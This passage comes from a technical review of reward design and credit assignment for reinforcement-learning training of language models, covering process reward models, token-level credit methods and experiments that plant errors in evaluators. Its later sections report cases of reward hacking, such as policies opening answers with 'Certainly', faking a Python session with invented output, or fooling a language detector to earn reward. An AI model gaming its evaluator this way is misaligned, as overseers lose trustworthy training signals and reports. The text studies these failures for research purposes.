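Lightman and colleagues tested the process reward model by having a fixed policy write many solutions to each problem and using the reward model to pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent examinations, with 100 solutions each, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two large reward models had different training data, so the researchers also trained small ones on identical solutions. The small models trained on step labels made better choices at every amount of data.

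The paper deliberately left out training a policy by reinforcement learning. Its experiments instead choose among solutions from a fixed policy, which is an easier test for a reward model because the policy can't learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Lightman and colleagues also cite earlier work by Uesato and others (2022), who found that step labels and outcome labels led to similar final performance on school-level mathematics.

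A policy trained on the product of step probabilities could raise its score by writing two steps as one, without improving the mathematics. If every step gets a probability of 0.95, a 20-step solution scores 0.36 and a 10-step solution scores 0.60. Adding up the step scores would instead reward extra steps.

A step's correctness also differs from its advantage. Restating the question accurately is a correct step, but it usually leaves the chance of success unchanged.

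*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes PRIME as a baseline. PRIME learns its process rewards from right-or-wrong outcomes instead of step labels. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on mathematics, the paper reports an average of 30.1% over six benchmarks with PRIME and 43.8% with GRPO. PRIME's six individual scores average about 26%, so one of the reported figures must be wrong. Either way, this is weak evidence against process rewards, because the untrained model scored 20.8% and a run that improves so little may have had unsuitable settings.

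### Splitting a score with the reward model

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, get token rewards from an ordinary reward model without retraining it. The reward model normally scores only the finished response, but the same calculation gives a score after every token. RED rewards each token with the change in this score:

reward of token t = score after token t − score before token t

When the token rewards are summed, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which response is best.

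The paper's example is the question of whether Walt Disney originally created Mickey Mouse. Suppose the reward model gives the prompt alone 0.1 and the finished answer 0.8, with these scores along the way:

| Part of the answer | Score before → after | RED reward | Sum of this reward and all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes," | 0.1 → 0.6 | +0.5 | 0.7 |
| The middle of the sentence | 0.6 → 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
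| The end of the sentence | 0.5 → 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

The rewards add up to 0.7, which is 0.8 minus 0.1.

The last column matters because a policy-gradient algorithm normally credits a token with all the rewards that follow it. That sum equals the final score minus the score just before the token. If the algorithm uses the full sum, RED is the whole-response score minus a different baseline at each position. The middle of the sentence lowered the score but still gets a positive multiplier, because the ending raised it again. Such a baseline reduces noise only if the reward model's score for unfinished text predicts the final score. It may predict it poorly, because reward models train on complete responses.

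Li, Li and colleagues tested RED with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On question answering, RED did better than PPO with a single score per response, both in reward and in GPT-4's ratings. The ratings are the better evidence, since a method that follows the reward model more closely should get more reward from it.

RED helped less when added to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. The paper attributes this to RLOO's dependence on good and varied samples. A simpler reason may be that RLOO uses only the total reward of each response. In that case, splitting the total over the tokens changes nothing, and the prompt's score cancels in the comparison.

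A competing method, attention-based credit, splits the score among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. In the same experiments, it did worse than ordinary PPO. This result fits poorly with the paper's claim that a redistribution need not be optimal to work well.

### Weighting tokens by entropy

Another family of methods keeps the whole-response score and changes how strongly it applies to each token. Many use entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was about the next token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice with probabilities of 99% and 1% has about 0.08 bits.

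He, Wu and colleagues prove that, on average, a token can't carry more information about the final score than its entropy. The near-certain choice can therefore carry at most 0.08 bits about success. A high-entropy token may also carry little information. For example, a free choice between "so" and "therefore" has high entropy but probably no effect on the answer.

To see which tokens matter in training, they divided tokens into four groups, or quadrants, by whether the response was right or wrong and whether the token's entropy was above or below average. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time and tested it on AIME 2024:

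- Training on low-entropy tokens from right responses took 5.5 times as many steps to match the accuracy from high-entropy ones. It also did 12% worse on the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.
- Among tokens from wrong responses, high-entropy ones led to higher accuracy and about 1.5 times faster convergence.

These differences may partly reflect the size of the updates, because near-certain tokens have gradients close to zero. The experiment also used only one model and one small test.

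Their method, HAPO, raises the multiplier of high-entropy tokens and lowers that of low-entropy ones without changing its sign. With the settings in the paper, the change is at most 10% of the response's advantage. In the earlier group of eight, the tokens of a right response would get between +1.56 and +1.90 instead of +1.73 each. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | Treatment of tokens within a response | 7-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
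|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 20.8 | 50.7 |
| GRPO | All equal | 43.8 | 53.9 |
| DAPO | All equal | 47.2 | 55.1 |
| Forking | Trains only on high-entropy tokens | 47.9 | 53.7 |
| HAPO | Up to 10% more or less | 48.6 | 57.0 |

DAPO is a refined version of GRPO that, among other changes, drops groups in which all responses get the same score. On the larger model, it closes 3.4 points of the 4.8-point gap between GRPO and HAPO without assigning credit more finely than GRPO does. HAPO still leads DAPO by 1.4 points on that model and by 1.9 on the smaller one.

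An ablation gives some support to the entropy weighting. Switching it off for one quadrant at a time lowered HAPO's score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and the high-entropy quadrants mattered most. Still, it is surprising that such small changes in weight could raise the score by several points, because multiplying advantages by random numbers between 0 and 1 hardly affected the results in the experiment by Li, Kang and colleagues described earlier. The ablation figures are averages of three runs, but the paper's tables don't show how much the runs varied.

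Entropy also doesn't indicate whether a token helped. *EP-GRPO* (2026) makes this objection to entropy-weighted methods in general. In the earlier example of a correct response with a slip and a repair, both would probably be high-entropy choices, so HAPO would reinforce the slip more strongly than GRPO does.

### Weighting tokens by sensitivity to a verdict

In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) start from the idea that adding a response's outcome to the prompt might shift a model's token probabilities in ways that reveal which tokens were good. They took 400 responses to mathematics problems and recalculated the probability of every token with each of two prompts added. One prompt lavishly praised the solution and called its final answer correct, while the other condemned the solution and called the answer wrong. If the shifts reflected credit, the two prompts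 should move a token's probability in opposite directions.

Between 82% and 85% of tokens hardly moved under either of the two prompts. Among those that moved under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore" moved the most, while digits and mathematical symbols barely moved. Other pairs of prompts, including correct and incorrect reference solutions, led to the same conclusions.

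The resulting method, CSCR, treats a large shift as a reason to give a token less credit:

1. Calculate each token's shift under the two prompts and keep the larger one, ignoring its sign.
2. Give tokens with a shift below 0.05 a weight of 1.
3. Reduce the weight of the others, more for larger shifts, but never below 0.8.
4. Rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the response, and multiply the GRPO advantage by them.

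For example, a shift of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.83. If 16% of tokens have that shift, rescaling raises their weight to about 0.85 and the weight of the rest to 1.03.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models for 300 steps. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 47.7 before training, 49.0 with GRPO and 53.7 with CSCR. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.6, 71.2 and 73.3. CSCR scored higher than GRPO on all five benchmarks with both models.

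The explanation for these gains is less convincing than the gains themselves. An ablation that gave sensitive tokens slightly more credit instead of less also improved on GRPO, though by less than CSCR did. If sensitive tokens deserved less credit, we would expect this change to hurt performance. Longer reasoning may also account for some of the improvement, since CSCR's responses grew from about 10,000 to 11,500 tokens while GRPO's stayed at or below 10,000.

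Stronger interventions made training collapse. Cutting the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 50% or 100% drove the reward towards zero. Another test used the direction of the shift to set the sign of the advantage for the most sensitive tokens. This reversed the sign for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but within about 30 updates the policy was repeating words like "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit.

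*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports related failures when training uses only tokens selected by how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. Responses can become extremely short, or their reasoning can become unstable. Ordinary tokens keep a response coherent, so a method that nearly ignores them can make responses incoherent even if it has found the important decisions.

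### Learning from a better-informed copy

When a model looks back at a response, a verdict alone gives it little information, while an error message or a correct solution gives it much more. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses such feedback to train the policy with a method called SDPO.

The policy first writes a response as usual. The same model then reads the prompt again together with feedback, and computes how likely it would now be to write each token of the original response. This second reading acts as the teacher. The advantage of a token is

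log (probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The response includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the policy gave the faulty "+ 1" a probability of 0.9, and the teacher gives it 0.1. Its advantage is then the natural logarithm of 0.1/0.9, or about −2.2. If the policy and teacher give a token the same probability, its advantage is zero. SDPO also calculates advantages for tokens the policy didn't generate, so it can directly raise the probability of an alternative.

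The teacher only processes existing text, which takes much less time than generating new responses. But a teacher that changes as fast as the policy makes training unstable. On programming problems, the best accuracy was 36.1% with an unrestrained teacher and 50.6% with one kept close to the initial model.

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the evaluator gives only a score. SDPO used correct responses from the same group as feedback for the failed ones, so it relied on the same evaluator as GRPO. After up to five hours of training, average accuracy was 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. SDPO was more accurate in seven of the ten combinations of model and task. Most of the average gain came from chemistry with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. SDPO's lead averaged about one point across the other nine combinations.

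The gap was larger on 131 programming problems with detailed feedback such as error messages and failed tests. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many responses. The tests used in training were a random half of those used for validation, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well either policy handles unfamiliar problems. SDPO could also use error messages from the training tests, while GRPO got only a score.

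An ablation tested the effect of this extra information separately from that of finer credit by averaging SDPO's advantages over each response and giving every token the same value, as GRPO does. This version still clearly beat GRPO, so the extra information helps even when credit is spread uniformly. Giving each token and its alternatives separate advantages improved results further.

Another test varied the feedback. After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the programming environment's output, 42.6% with only one of the policy's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. The first two figures are close to GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO trained for 80 steps. So on these problems, a finer signal built from the policy's own solutions alone may have had only a small advantage over whole-response scores.

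SDPO also depends on the model's ability to recognise its own mistakes. Its lead shrank with smaller Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Mixing the two kinds of advantage helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt stronger ones.

He, Wu and Wang got less favourable results when they used SDPO as a baseline. SDPO fell below GRPO in nine of ten comparisons and on average hardly improved on the untrained models. The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because He, Wu and Wang tested smaller models, whose responses were long mathematical arguments, and showed the teacher only the correct final answer. Knowing the answer may not help a model find a faulty step thousands of tokens earlier, whereas an error message can point almost directly to the fault.

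### Errors in the finer scores

If training credits each step with its own score, an evaluator that wrongly rejects a correct step causes training to discourage only that step. Multiplying the step scores together removes this protection, because one wrong rejection lowers the score of the whole solution. An evaluator that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps will reject at least one step in about a third of correct 20-step solutions.

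But scoring parts requires finer judgements, and a learned judge gets some of them wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of evaluator errors and report that about 20% of the labels in the dataset released by Lightman and colleagues are wrong. They also report that a fixed process reward model loses accuracy as training changes the policy's responses.

In one study, researchers trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model. Rephrasing the policy's responses then removed 43% of the gain in reward. If training had raised the average reward from 0.40 to 0.60, for example, the rephrased responses would score about 0.51. That part of the gain depended on wording that the reward model scored too highly, which is an exploitable error.

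Gupta and Joshi report that Agrawal and others used a process reward model to score whole responses. Reward and accuracy diverged, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

These two results mainly concern the evaluator, although people sometimes take them as a reason to distrust finer credit. They show that replacing an exact answer check with a learned step scorer can hurt training more than the added detail helps. In the run by Agrawal and others, the score applied to the whole response, so credit diffused as in ordinary GRPO. Neither result shows that separate credit for each step does more harm than a single score from an equally unreliable model.

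CSCR and HAPO avoid this risk because the answer checker still decides the sign of every update. For the same reason, they can't correct the sign for good steps in a wrong response.

### How fair the comparisons are

A training comparison isolates the effect of finer credit only if both methods get the same computation, equally careful tuning and enough repeated runs. Zhang's survey of credit assignment audits reporting practices in 42 papers, including whether each paper matches computing budgets, reports overhead and gives a measure of uncertainty. The papers are not a random sample, and Zhang warns against treating figures from them as rates for the whole field. Zhang also declines to rank methods across papers, because their experiments differ too much.

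The comparisons in this section vary considerably on the same points. Hübotter and colleagues gave SDPO and GRPO equal training time on the science and tool tasks, tuned both, and repeated the programming runs with three random seeds. But the science results are peak scores, which favour a method whose accuracy fluctuates.

He, Wu and Wang gave each method the same number of updates, which doesn't account for the two extra readings of each response that CSCR needs. They also used one learning rate for every method, though the best value may differ between methods. Each benchmark score averages 32 answers per problem, which reduces the randomness of the test but not the differences between training runs. This matters because their baseline was weak, with GRPO improving the smaller model by only 1.3 points.

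Few methods check their token credits against anything, and a higher benchmark score alone doesn't establish that a method credited the right tokens. In Zhang's audit, 32 of the 42 papers propose a method to address the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps. The survey recommends comparing these methods' credits with the results of new continuations, as in the resampling experiments.

### The case for one score

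The theoretical argument for a single score is that its mistakes average out if the evaluator is right. Finer scores from a learned model reduce noise but can push the policy in the wrong direction every time. Shen and colleagues describe a common way to choose between the two, called generalized advantage estimation. It has a setting λ between 0 and 1. When the only reward comes at the end and training doesn't discount it, the two extremes are:

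| Setting | Advantage of a token before the end |
|---|---|
| λ = 1 | Final score − estimated value before the token |
| λ = 0 | Estimated value after the token − estimated value before it |

With λ = 1, the value estimate serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but leave the average update correct. With λ = 0, the value estimates determine the credit of every token except the last, and their errors can reverse the direction of learning. This risk is serious if the value network compares steps as poorly as the networks tested in the VinePPO experiments.

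As a rough calculation, suppose a step scorer always overrates some habit by 5 percentage points. For a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time, a single right-or-wrong score for the whole response has a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaged over about 75 responses that show the habit, these scores have a standard error of 5 points, and with more responses the average becomes more accurate than the step scorer. The noisy but correct whole-response score is therefore better for habits that appear in thousands of responses, though the biased step score may be much more useful for a decision that occurs only a few times.

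Before they add a step scorer, developers can also improve whole-response training in ways that take fewer resources. DAPO achieved most of HAPO's gain over GRPO on the larger model, and the Optimal Token Baseline reduced noise without scoring any step. A single score from an exact checker gives the policy less to exploit than a learned model that scores thousands of steps.

The argument is weakest for long responses to hard problems, where the policy almost never succeeds and the single score provides almost no signal. Gupta and Joshi describe a compromise that uses the process reward model only when every response in a group fails. In the study they cite, this avoided the exploitation that occurred when the process reward model supplied the reward throughout. The protection should be weaker on harder problems. With groups of eight, a policy that succeeds half the time fails every attempt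 in only 0.4% of groups, but one that succeeds 1% of the time does so in 92%. On the hardest problems, the process reward model would therefore again supply most of the training signal.

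## Experiments with errors planted in the evaluator

To find out how evaluator errors affect training, researchers take a checker they trust, falsify some of its verdicts and train a policy on the altered set. They then test the policy with the original checker and compare it with a policy trained without the false verdicts.

### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python programs, and flipped the evaluator's verdicts at random. They varied J, the factor by which random errors shrink the average signal. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, with the switch at about zero.

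Their theory predicts this pattern. If p is the share of wrong responses to a prompt and σ the standard deviation of the observed scores, p falls at a speed proportional to

(J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

In theory, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not how good it becomes, because p eventually reaches zero with any positive J. Real training runs stop long before that, though. Gupta and Joshi list a final score of 20.8 for Rad and colleagues' clean run. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

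The formula may explain why false positives do more harm here. Suppose 15% of responses are right. An evaluator that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 60% of right ones has a J of 0.3 and a σ of 0.35, so J/σ is 0.85. Swapping the two error rates leaves J unchanged but raises σ to 0.48, which lowers J/σ to 0.63. Once the policy is right more than half the time, false negatives slow learning more than false positives do.

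### Flipping whole groups or single responses

The same error rate can do different amounts of damage depending on how the errors fall within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In some runs, they flipped every test result for a whole group of responses at once. In others, they flipped results for one response, or for one test, at a time. The table gives the best validation reward, which is roughly the share of tests passed, when they flipped 10% of results:

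| What flips together | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | GLM4, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the rows with errors come from only one or two runs, so the differences between them are uncertain, but both models did worse when the errors fell on single responses.

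When the evaluator flips every score in a group, each score r becomes 1 − r and every advantage changes sign. If this happens with a probability of 10%, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one. Flips of single scores distort the comparison between responses in the group. In the earlier group of two right and six wrong responses, the average correlation between correct and computed advantages is about 0.78 with single flips and 0.80 with whole-group flips, so the two kinds of error are nearly equally harmful in a mixed group like this.

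The difference is much larger in unanimous groups. If all eight responses are right, flipping the whole group leaves all the scores equal, so there is still no update. With single flips, at least one of the eight scores is wrong 57% of the time, which creates an update when correct scores would produce none. Late in training, the models passed almost 90% of the tests, so many groups were probably unanimous.

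Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips with the Qwen3 model. The clean runs scored 0.890, averaged over two late evaluations. Runs with up to 20% flips stayed within 1 percentage point of this, and runs with 30% were 2 points lower. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. These are good results for such high error rates, but the 95% interval for the difference at 20% extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they don't establish that 20% is safe.

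Gupta and Joshi cite this paper for the advice to prioritise precision, meaning that evaluators should above all avoid false positives. The paper's current version no longer supports that advice. Its test of unequal error rates makes one random decision about whether to flip all the passes in a group, and another about whether to flip all the failures. If only one set is flipped, all scores become equal and the group produces no update. If both are flipped, the advantages reverse. Swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so the test can't show which error is worse.

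Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped rewards for whole mathematics questions and trained with PPO in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark with 40% of questions flipped, and reached 75.85% with none flipped. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and under the theory it should only have learned more slowly. Something about the model or its training settings must also have mattered.

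### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

One such setting is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Without the penalty, a weaker signal only makes the policy take longer to reach the same result. With it, the score pulls the policy towards right answers, the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model, and training settles where the two balance. Random errors weaken only the score's pull, so training settles closer to the reference model.

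Suppose a policy maximises the average score minus a drift penalty of strength β, without GRPO's division by σ. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) when the scores are correct and by e^(J/β) when they contain random errors. If clean training raises the success rate from 25% to 90%, the odds rise from 1/3 to 9, a factor of 27. With J = 0.4 the factor is only 27^0.4, or about 3.7, and the success rate stops at about 55% however long training continues.

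In *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), El Mansouri and others trained models for a fixed number of epochs with this penalty but without clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Gupta and Joshi report that independent random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in these experiments, depending strongly on the model. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. These losses are compatible with Rad and colleagues' theory, which assumes unlimited training and no penalty, but they show that the theory guarantees little in an ordinary run.

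### Errors with a trigger

Random errors give the policy nothing to aim at. To compare them with errors that a policy can learn to produce, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO for up to 500 steps, with four responses per problem. This is the share of new problems that each model solved in a single attempt, in percent:

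| Planted error | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
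| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

False negatives tied to a trigger did little harm because the policy could avoid the trigger and still earn rewards for right answers. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, although later than usual.

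False positives tied to a trigger word stopped or reversed learning. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy learned to open its responses with that word and otherwise reasoned normally. Once nearly every response began this way, nearly every score was 1 and the groups no longer produced a signal, so accuracy stopped rising. When the trigger was "python", the policy imitated a Python session and invented the output. For the problem above, it wrote −33.054 instead of 79.637. Because training reinforced the whole response, rewarding the word also reinforced the invented calculations that led to wrong answers.

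Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. One is how often the trigger appears before training. The other, the conditional advantage, is the average advantage of responses containing the trigger when the exact checker scores them. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the rest of their group. They tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

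| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Product of the two | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear as the policy learned to solve the problems without them. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau. The product of a trigger's frequency and its conditional advantage doesn't correctly rank even these four cases by loss of accuracy. The trigger with the largest product did moderate harm, while one with a negative product half that size made the policy collapse. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless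 summarise the results by saying that the loss of accuracy follows this product, which Egashira and colleagues don't calculate.

Responses in the "python" style are almost always wrong, so their average reward is about the share that the checker accepts. If it accepts all of them, no other behaviour can get a higher reward. If it accepts 80%, the trigger gives more reward until the policy is right more than 80% of the time without it. At 50%, the policy can reach that point much sooner. Egashira and colleagues also tested the 80% and 50% versions. At 80%, there was a long delay but no complete collapse, and the Qwen model started to collapse and then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, training was close to normal. Conditional advantage can't explain these differences, because it uses the exact checker's scores, which don't depend on how often the faulty checker accepts the trigger.

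A planted error can affect training only if the policy produces its trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote the trigger, "python", during training, so the error had no effect on it.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that an evaluator's error rate poorly predicts how much its errors harm training. In another test, the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. Each rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a rule that accepted both kinds, but training went worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate. The main pattern held over three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

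Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to make progress delayed instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### The model's own mistakes as answer keys

An evaluator can also make errors because its stored answers are wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using wrong answers from the same model as the answer keys. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME problems and 8.5% lower on AMC problems. The policy did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. In a separate series of experiments, the average drop in accuracy across the benchmarks grew steadily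 from 1.5% when one answer key in ten was wrong to 9.8% when all were wrong.

A wrong key rejects the right answer every time, unlike a random flip. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a question in 25% of its attempts, the stored wrong answer in 40% and other wrong answers in 35%. The false-negative rate is 100% and the false-positive rate is 40/75, or 53%, so J for this question is −0.53. Training pushes the policy from the right answer towards the stored wrong one.

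There was no collapse like the one with "python", though we might expect one if J is negative for every question. This is probably because each question has its own wrong answer, so the policy can't learn a single trick that works on all of them. The answer format does carry over to new questions. The damage is clearer when the policy gets several attempts per problem, where it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model.

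Using random numbers as answer keys did more harm, leaving accuracy between 6.7% and 27.8% below that of the untrained model. Updates are rare in this setting, because hardly any response matches a random number between 1 and 1,000, and a group in which every response fails produces no update. But in a group of 16, a single accidental match gets an advantage of 3.9. The policy may have deteriorated because the few updates that occur are large and carry no information about the right answer.

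### Gains from random rewards

Shao and others found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. An evaluator that awards 1 or 0 at random has a J of zero, so its rewards should not improve the policy. Gupta and Joshi add that the effect largely vanished on AIME 2025, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. They describe three competing explanations.

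Shao and others attribute the gain to clipping, which can favour whatever the policy already tends to do. Suppose an update may change a token's probability by at most 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which never restrains it because no probability can exceed 1, though clipping still limits how far it can fall. Even random rewards can therefore strengthen behaviour that is already common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

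Wu and others, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a benchmark that the model can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may have made it easier for the model to recall memorized answers.

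Chen and others, in *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026), object that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. They also found gains with models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen can't explain, and suggest that the strength of the starting model explains the gains instead.

The three groups used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so nobody has settled the question. Contamination accounts well for the contrast between old and new benchmarks, but not for gains in other model families. There is less dispute that an improvement on an old benchmark doesn't show that the evaluator supplied useful information, so experiments with planted errors need a comparison run with random rewards.

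Zhu and Kang mainly criticize an experiment in which Shao and others trained with wrong answer keys and reported accuracy within 5% of clean training. When Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys, they found that at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. This mistake can't explain the gains from random rewards, which are assigned by coin toss without an answer key, although Zhu and Kang are sometimes cited as refuting that result.

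### Correcting the scores for known error rates

If someone knows how often an evaluator errs, they can try to undo the effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The backward correction starts from the formula for the average observed score, which is the false-positive rate plus J times the true score. Solving for the true score gives

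corrected score = (observed score − false-positive rate) / J

With planted error rates of 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7. An accepted response gets a corrected score of (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. A right response passes 80% of the time, so its corrected score averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong response passes 10% of the time, so its score averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The corrected scores are right on average, but they become very noisy when J is small. At J = 0.1, the gap between an accepted and a rejected response grows from 1.43 to 10.

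The forward correction avoids dividing by J and needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted response by that rate, here 0.2, and the gradient of a rejected one by the rate minus 1, or −0.8. The average multiplier is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, the update discourages wrong responses and neither encourages nor discourages right ones, so the share of right ones rises.

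Neither correction works if GRPO standardises the scores afterwards, because subtracting one constant from every score in a group and dividing by another does not change the standardised advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly as multipliers, in place of GRPO's advantages.

The corrections also have a limited effect in theory. With random errors, the average direction of the update is already right, and neither correction changes it. The forward weights equal the observed score minus 0.8, so they amount to a different baseline. The backward correction is a baseline of 0.1 with a larger step. Egashira and colleagues likewise describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The larger step can still matter when there is a drift penalty, because dividing by J restores the original balance between score and penalty.

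Both corrections brought Qwen and Llama models close to the results of training without planted errors on six mathematics benchmarks when the planted error rates were 10% and 20%. Cai and colleagues then kept the false-positive rate at 20% and made the false-negative rate depend on the answer's format, with 5% for standard formats and 45% for others. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 20.3 across the benchmarks before training, 17.6 after uncorrected training, 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward correction.

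Uncorrected training made the model worse, which is odd because J was positive for both formats. Part of the large gain may come from replacing GRPO's standardised advantages rather than from knowing the error rates. Consistent with this, the forward correction worked about equally well with a false-negative rate somewhat above or below the true one, although the backward correction did worse with overestimated rates.

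For a real answer checker, Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected responses to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, and the language model overturns 8 of 40 sampled rejections. That suggests 80 of the 400 rejections are false negatives, or about 12% of the 680 correct responses. Using this estimate with the forward correction raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone across four models. El Mansouri and others estimated the error rates of real reward models on labelled examples and obtained gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

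The corrections can fail when errors depend on the question. With wrong answer keys for half of the questions, Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction did no better than plain GRPO and stayed more than 3% below clean training on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi note that it failed even when given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to exploit, but there is little reason to expect them to help. Both treat all accepted responses alike, so a fake Python session gets the same multiplier as a correct calculation.

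### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Most of these experiments draw a new random error for each attempt. But as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, a real test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it on every attempt. A policy that keeps submitting that program earns an average of 0.2 under a random false-positive rate of 20%, but 1 under the real suite. The high tolerance for random flips that Plesner and colleagues found therefore doesn't carry over to persistent errors, as they acknowledge.

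Egashira and colleagues' triggers are persistent, but the researchers chose them in advance, and most were phrases the policy already used. A real weakness may be so obscure that the policy never finds it, or a judge may have several weaknesses that interact. These experiments show what happens once a policy finds an exploitable error, but not how often policies find one.

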